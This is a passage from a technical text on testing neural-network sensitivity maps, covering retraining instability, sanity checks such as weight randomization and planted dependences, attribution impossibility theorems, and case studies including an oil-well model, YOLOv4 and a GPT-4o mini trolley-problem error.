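Because black-box methods have implementation invariance, their maps cannot show how a network calculates its output. For example, the product in y1 satisfies

2·x2·x3 = ½·(x2 + x3)² − ½·(x2 − x3)²

One network could multiply x2 by x3, while another could square their sum and their difference. Both would have exactly the same map.

An analyst who can read a network's internal values can treat them as extra outputs and give each its own row in the map. Miao and Matveev did this for the first hidden layer of their diabetes network. Blood pressure and insulin influenced that layer very strongly but affected the final prediction much less, so a map of the final output alone would not have shown their effect on the hidden layer. The extra rows show what the hidden units respond to, but not how the next layer uses them.

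### Retrained networks

A sensitivity map of one network can suggest which inputs a new network would need, but the analyst has to train the new network to check. Miao and Matveev retrained theirs on glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, which they judged the four most influential inputs. Accuracy on 200 test patients was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs and about 69% for the other four. At that sample size, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between four and eight inputs could be due to chance, but the 11-point difference between the two sets of four probably is not.

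Retraining can also change the map even when the inputs stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can simultaneously agree with each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties. If two inputs carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, while another produces a model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that agrees with both models must change between them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Most of the paper's quantitative results are for gradient-boosted trees, but the basic argument applies to any model for which retraining can reverse the order of the inputs.

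Their remedy is to average the scores over several trained models. Let Δ be the average difference between two inputs' scores and σ its standard deviation across training runs. The number of models they recommend is

M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

Averaging sensitivity scores over separately trained models reduces the chance of ranking two inputs in the wrong order. If the difference between their scores is normally distributed across models, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, and σ is twice Δ, a single model reverses the ranking about 31% of the time. Averaging 11 models lowers this to 5%. If Δ is 0, no number of models is enough to rank the inputs, and the correct result is a tie. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so someone who has to explain one deployed model still needs that model's own map.

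### The drilling model

The clearest case of a sensitivity map that describes the model but not the world comes from the oil-well network of Tunkiel and colleagues. The sensor that measures the well's angle is 23 metres behind the drill bit, and the network's 100 outputs fill in the missing angles. Its 643 inputs are 85 earlier angle readings and 558 readings of torque, rotation speed and drilling speed, which are available all the way to the bit.

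One test shifted all 85 angle readings together by 10% of their range, as a badly calibrated sensor would. The first predicted angle moved by almost the same amount, and shifting the other measurements hardly affected it. Both results are reasonable, because a well cannot bend sharply and the prediction has to continue from the last known angle.

In the map of torque readings against predicted angles, half of the area for readings inside the gap should have been zero, but it was not. Torque 15 metres into the gap, for example, cannot affect the angle of the hole at 5 metres, because the drill has already cut that part. Tunkiel and colleagues think that the angle already achieved instead affects how the driller operates the drill, and that the network uses the resulting correlation. They expect the network to predict well during ordinary drilling but to perform poorly as a simulator in which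 users can change the settings freely.

The map shows only that the predictions depend on these later readings. It took knowledge of drilling to recognize that this dependence is physically impossible, and the explanation based on drillers' habits remains a hypothesis. Only retraining could show whether the network can do without angle readings more than 10 metres before the gap. The map suggests that it can, because those readings had little effect on the predictions, but the full input length gave the smallest error when Tunkiel and colleagues originally tuned the network.

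### A zebra labelled as a cat

Novello and colleagues used masks to examine a mistake by the object detector YOLOv4, which had labelled a zebra as a cat. Their HSIC map highlighted the bottom right corner of the photograph, which contained a real cat. The version of RISE for object detectors did not highlight the cat, even with many samples and several grid sizes.

The HSIC map is good evidence that blacking out the corner region affected the detection, but weaker evidence that the cat caused the wrong label. The detection score combines the box's position, its class and the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, so hiding the corner might have affected the position or the confidence instead of the class. The disagreement between the two methods is another reason for caution. A direct test would be to cover only the cat and check whether the detector still labels the zebra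 as a cat.

### A trolley heading the wrong way

In 2025, Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study a reasoning error in GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it. In their altered version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered "false" to the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time.

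Kang and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the correct answer, "true", on each masked prompt. The Shapley values were most negative for the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX also found a negative four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle but irrelevant to the altered one, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the familiar version.

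This explanation is plausible, but the masks hide about half of the words, so many of the altered prompts lack "away". Some of these prompts may be close to the original puzzle, for which "false" is a defensible answer. The interaction could therefore reflect both the error and sensible responses to changed prompts. To separate the two, the analyst could keep the whole text and replace only "trolley" with a less familiar word, such as "wagon". A large fall in the error rate would confirm that the familiar wording misleads the model.

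### Repeating the map with new seeds

The easiest check is to compute the map twice with different random seeds and correlate the two sets of scores. Suppose the true scores have variance s² across the inputs, and each estimate adds an independent error with variance e². The expected correlation between the two maps is then

r = s² / (s² + e²)

and the correlation of either map with the true scores is √r. For example, if two maps have a correlation of 0.64, each has a correlation of about 0.8 with the map that an unlimited number of runs would give.

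Agreement between two sensitivity maps is evidence of their accuracy only if the runs that produced them are independent. An unscrambled Sobol' sequence produces the same points every time, so the two maps would match exactly however inaccurate they were. Even with new seeds, the comparison cannot detect errors that both maps share, such as those from an unsuitable baseline value.

### Randomizing the weights

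If a sensitivity map looks the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, the map cannot describe what the network has learned. It may just follow the edges or bright areas of the image. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for gradient-based maps in 2018.

In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tested whether training affected the sensitivity maps of a weather network that had badly predicted rainfall during Hurricane Laura in 2020. They used Integrated Gradients to compute maps for the trained network and for five copies with random weights. They also compared the random copies' maps with one another, because networks with the same architecture can have similar maps whatever their weights are. The random copies' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's map, so training had clearly affected the map. The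 result was the same for 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 with very large errors.

Black-box maps need this check too, because even a random network may respond more to a large bright region than to a dark one. Sobol' indices are only shares of the variance, so the analyst should also compare the output variance itself. The check requires access to the weights, and passing it does not prove that the scores are correct.

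### Planting a known dependence

An analyst can also test a method on a case with a known answer. Tunkiel and colleagues used the formula for the flow of a liquid through a nozzle:

Q = c·π·r²·√(2·Δp/ρ)

Here c is a constant for the nozzle, r its radius, Δp the pressure difference and ρ the density of the liquid. The researchers computed sensitivities from the formula, then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to imitate it and repeated the analysis. The forest predicted new cases with an R² of 0.976. Its overall distribution of sensitivities was similar to the formula's, but its sensitivities changed very differently with an input's value. Even an accurate model can therefore have misleading local sensitivities. This kind of test cannot separate errors in the model from errors in the method.

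Adding a known term to the output of an existing network avoids this difficulty and requires no training. For example, the analyst can add a new random input u, uniform on [−1, 1], to y1. This raises the variance from 7/9 to 10/9, so u should have first-order and total indices of 0.3. Adding 2·u1·u2 instead tests whether the method can detect interactions, since u1 and u2 should each have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 4/11. For methods that score every input from one shared sample, such as HSIC, it also helps to include an input that the network never receives. Its true score is 0, so its estimated score shows the noise level.

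These additions test the estimator and the code but not the effect of masks on the network. To test that effect, the analyst can stamp a small mark on every training image of one class, train a network and check whether the map highlights the mark. If it doesn't, the analyst can add the mark to images of other classes to check that the network uses it before concluding that the map is wrong.

### Predicting new outputs

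An analyst can test a map that assigns an additive effect to each input, or a list of interactions, by calculating its R² on new random masks, as in the tests of SPEX. Even an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of √0.1, or about 32% of the output's standard deviation.

RISE, HSIC and total indices only rank the inputs, so the analyst can test whether hiding the five highest-ranked cells changes the output more than hiding five others. The choice of comparison matters. Lucatelli and colleagues compared removing inputs in the order of their map with removing them at random and with removing the numerically largest inputs first. They never removed the most recent value of the predicted quantity at the same location, because the network copies it almost directly to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked good.

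Lucatelli and colleagues also set each of the 166 input fields (one weather variable at one of the two input times) to its average, one at a time, and compared the changes in the prediction with the map. The map identified the influential fields better than their size did. For the rainfall during Hurricane Laura, the influential fields were mainly pressure patterns and temperatures at high altitudes, while moisture and winds ranked low. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the network relies on large-scale weather patterns instead of the direct causes of rain.

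### An impossibility theorem

The checks so far ask whether a map is accurate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that even perfectly accurate scores can be useless for some questions. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output over the baseline distribution as the starting point:

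Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the same score it would get for its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one input moves by at most δ from its current value, for example whether a higher income would raise a predicted credit score. It requires two conditions:

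- The input can move continuously beyond this small range, and the baseline distribution includes values outside it.
- The possible models include functions with any behaviour under consideration inside the range and two linear pieces outside it. Networks built from the common ReLU units, whose response is two straight lines joined at a bend, can represent such functions if they are large enough.

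Suppose a user must decide from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. By the theorem, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all these models.

An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1. The function f(x) = x rises everywhere, and its input has a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 by completeness. Now take a function that equals 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. It also goes from 0 to 1, so the score is again 1, but the output is falling near x = 1. If we change this second function to equal 1.5 everywhere below 0.5, it behaves the same near x = 1 but the score becomes −0.5. The example extends to networks with many inputs by linearity, because inputs with no effect have a score of 0.

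The theorem is about the worst case, but the problem also occurs in simple families of functions. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, where a has a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The score is 0.4·a − 1, which is positive when a is above 2.5, and the slope is 2·a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the case for about 30% of the functions.

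Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard for Shapley values because the questions concerned single pixels, while the estimates came from hiding groups of pixels.

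### Which sampling methods the theorem covers

The theorem covers Shapley values however the analyst estimates them, including by permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and OddSHAP. Most other sampling methods are not complete. For y1 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, complete scores must add up to 3, or to 2 if the analyst measures the change from the average output over random masks:

| Method | Scores for x1, x2 and x3 | Sum |
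|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Leaving out one input | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| RISE | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Total index | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 |
| HSIC | 0.045, 0.036, 0.036 | 0.117 |

The theorem therefore does not cover the last four methods, but this does not make them reliable for the same questions. In the example with one input, setting the input to 0 lowers the output by 1 for both the rising function and the one that equals 3x and then 2 − x. The total index is also 1 for both functions, and it has no sign. Bilodeau and colleagues mention RISE among the methods that often work better in practice but lack a theory of when they can be trusted.

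The theorem also does not directly cover words that are either present or absent, because it assumes inputs with many possible values. Shapley values can still fail to show how deleting a word changes the score. For example, each word in "never fails" has a Shapley value of 0.5, but deleting either one lowers the score by 2.

### Testing the question directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all when one input moves within a range of length δ. If the output never changes faster than a rate L, the probability that n random runs detect a change of size ε is

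1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

This is because an output that has changed by ε at some point cannot return to its starting value within a distance of ε/L on either side. If this point is not too close to the end of the range, a random run shows a change with probability at least 2ε/(L·δ). The test also never gives a false positive, because an output that does not depend on the input never changes.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs move together. For ten pixels, a run must fall in the right 40% of all ten ranges, which happens about once in 9,500 runs. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 22,000 runs, close to the roughly 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues give.

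Many practical questions are narrower and need far fewer runs. For example, two forward passes show whether blacking out a watermark changes the diagnosis for one X-ray. A map can help users choose which of thousands of such tests to run. The individual runs are also worth keeping, because the theorem only limits a user who sees just the final scores. In the one-input example, runs at 0.9 and 1.1 show whether the output is rising or falling.

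### Do maps help people?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the eight versions of Shapley values they compared help people judge risky cases. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, saw each case with the model's score and either an explanation from one of the eight versions or no explanation. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers assigned explanations at random and adjusted the results for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

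No explanation reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. For the best version, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or some harm. Three of the eight versions did raise confidence, making the odds of a higher confidence rating about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may rely too much on a model, and decisions in the study were much less accurate when the model's score was wrong.

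Technical tests did not predict which explanations people would find useful. The version with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score but the lowest rating for clarity. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to use.

This study used logistic regression and boosted trees, so the results may not apply to maps of images or long prompts. Participants also judged the cases, not the model. Testing whether maps help people correct a network would need a different design. For example, researchers could plant a fault in the network, give the map to only half of the participants, and count how many in each group find the fault.
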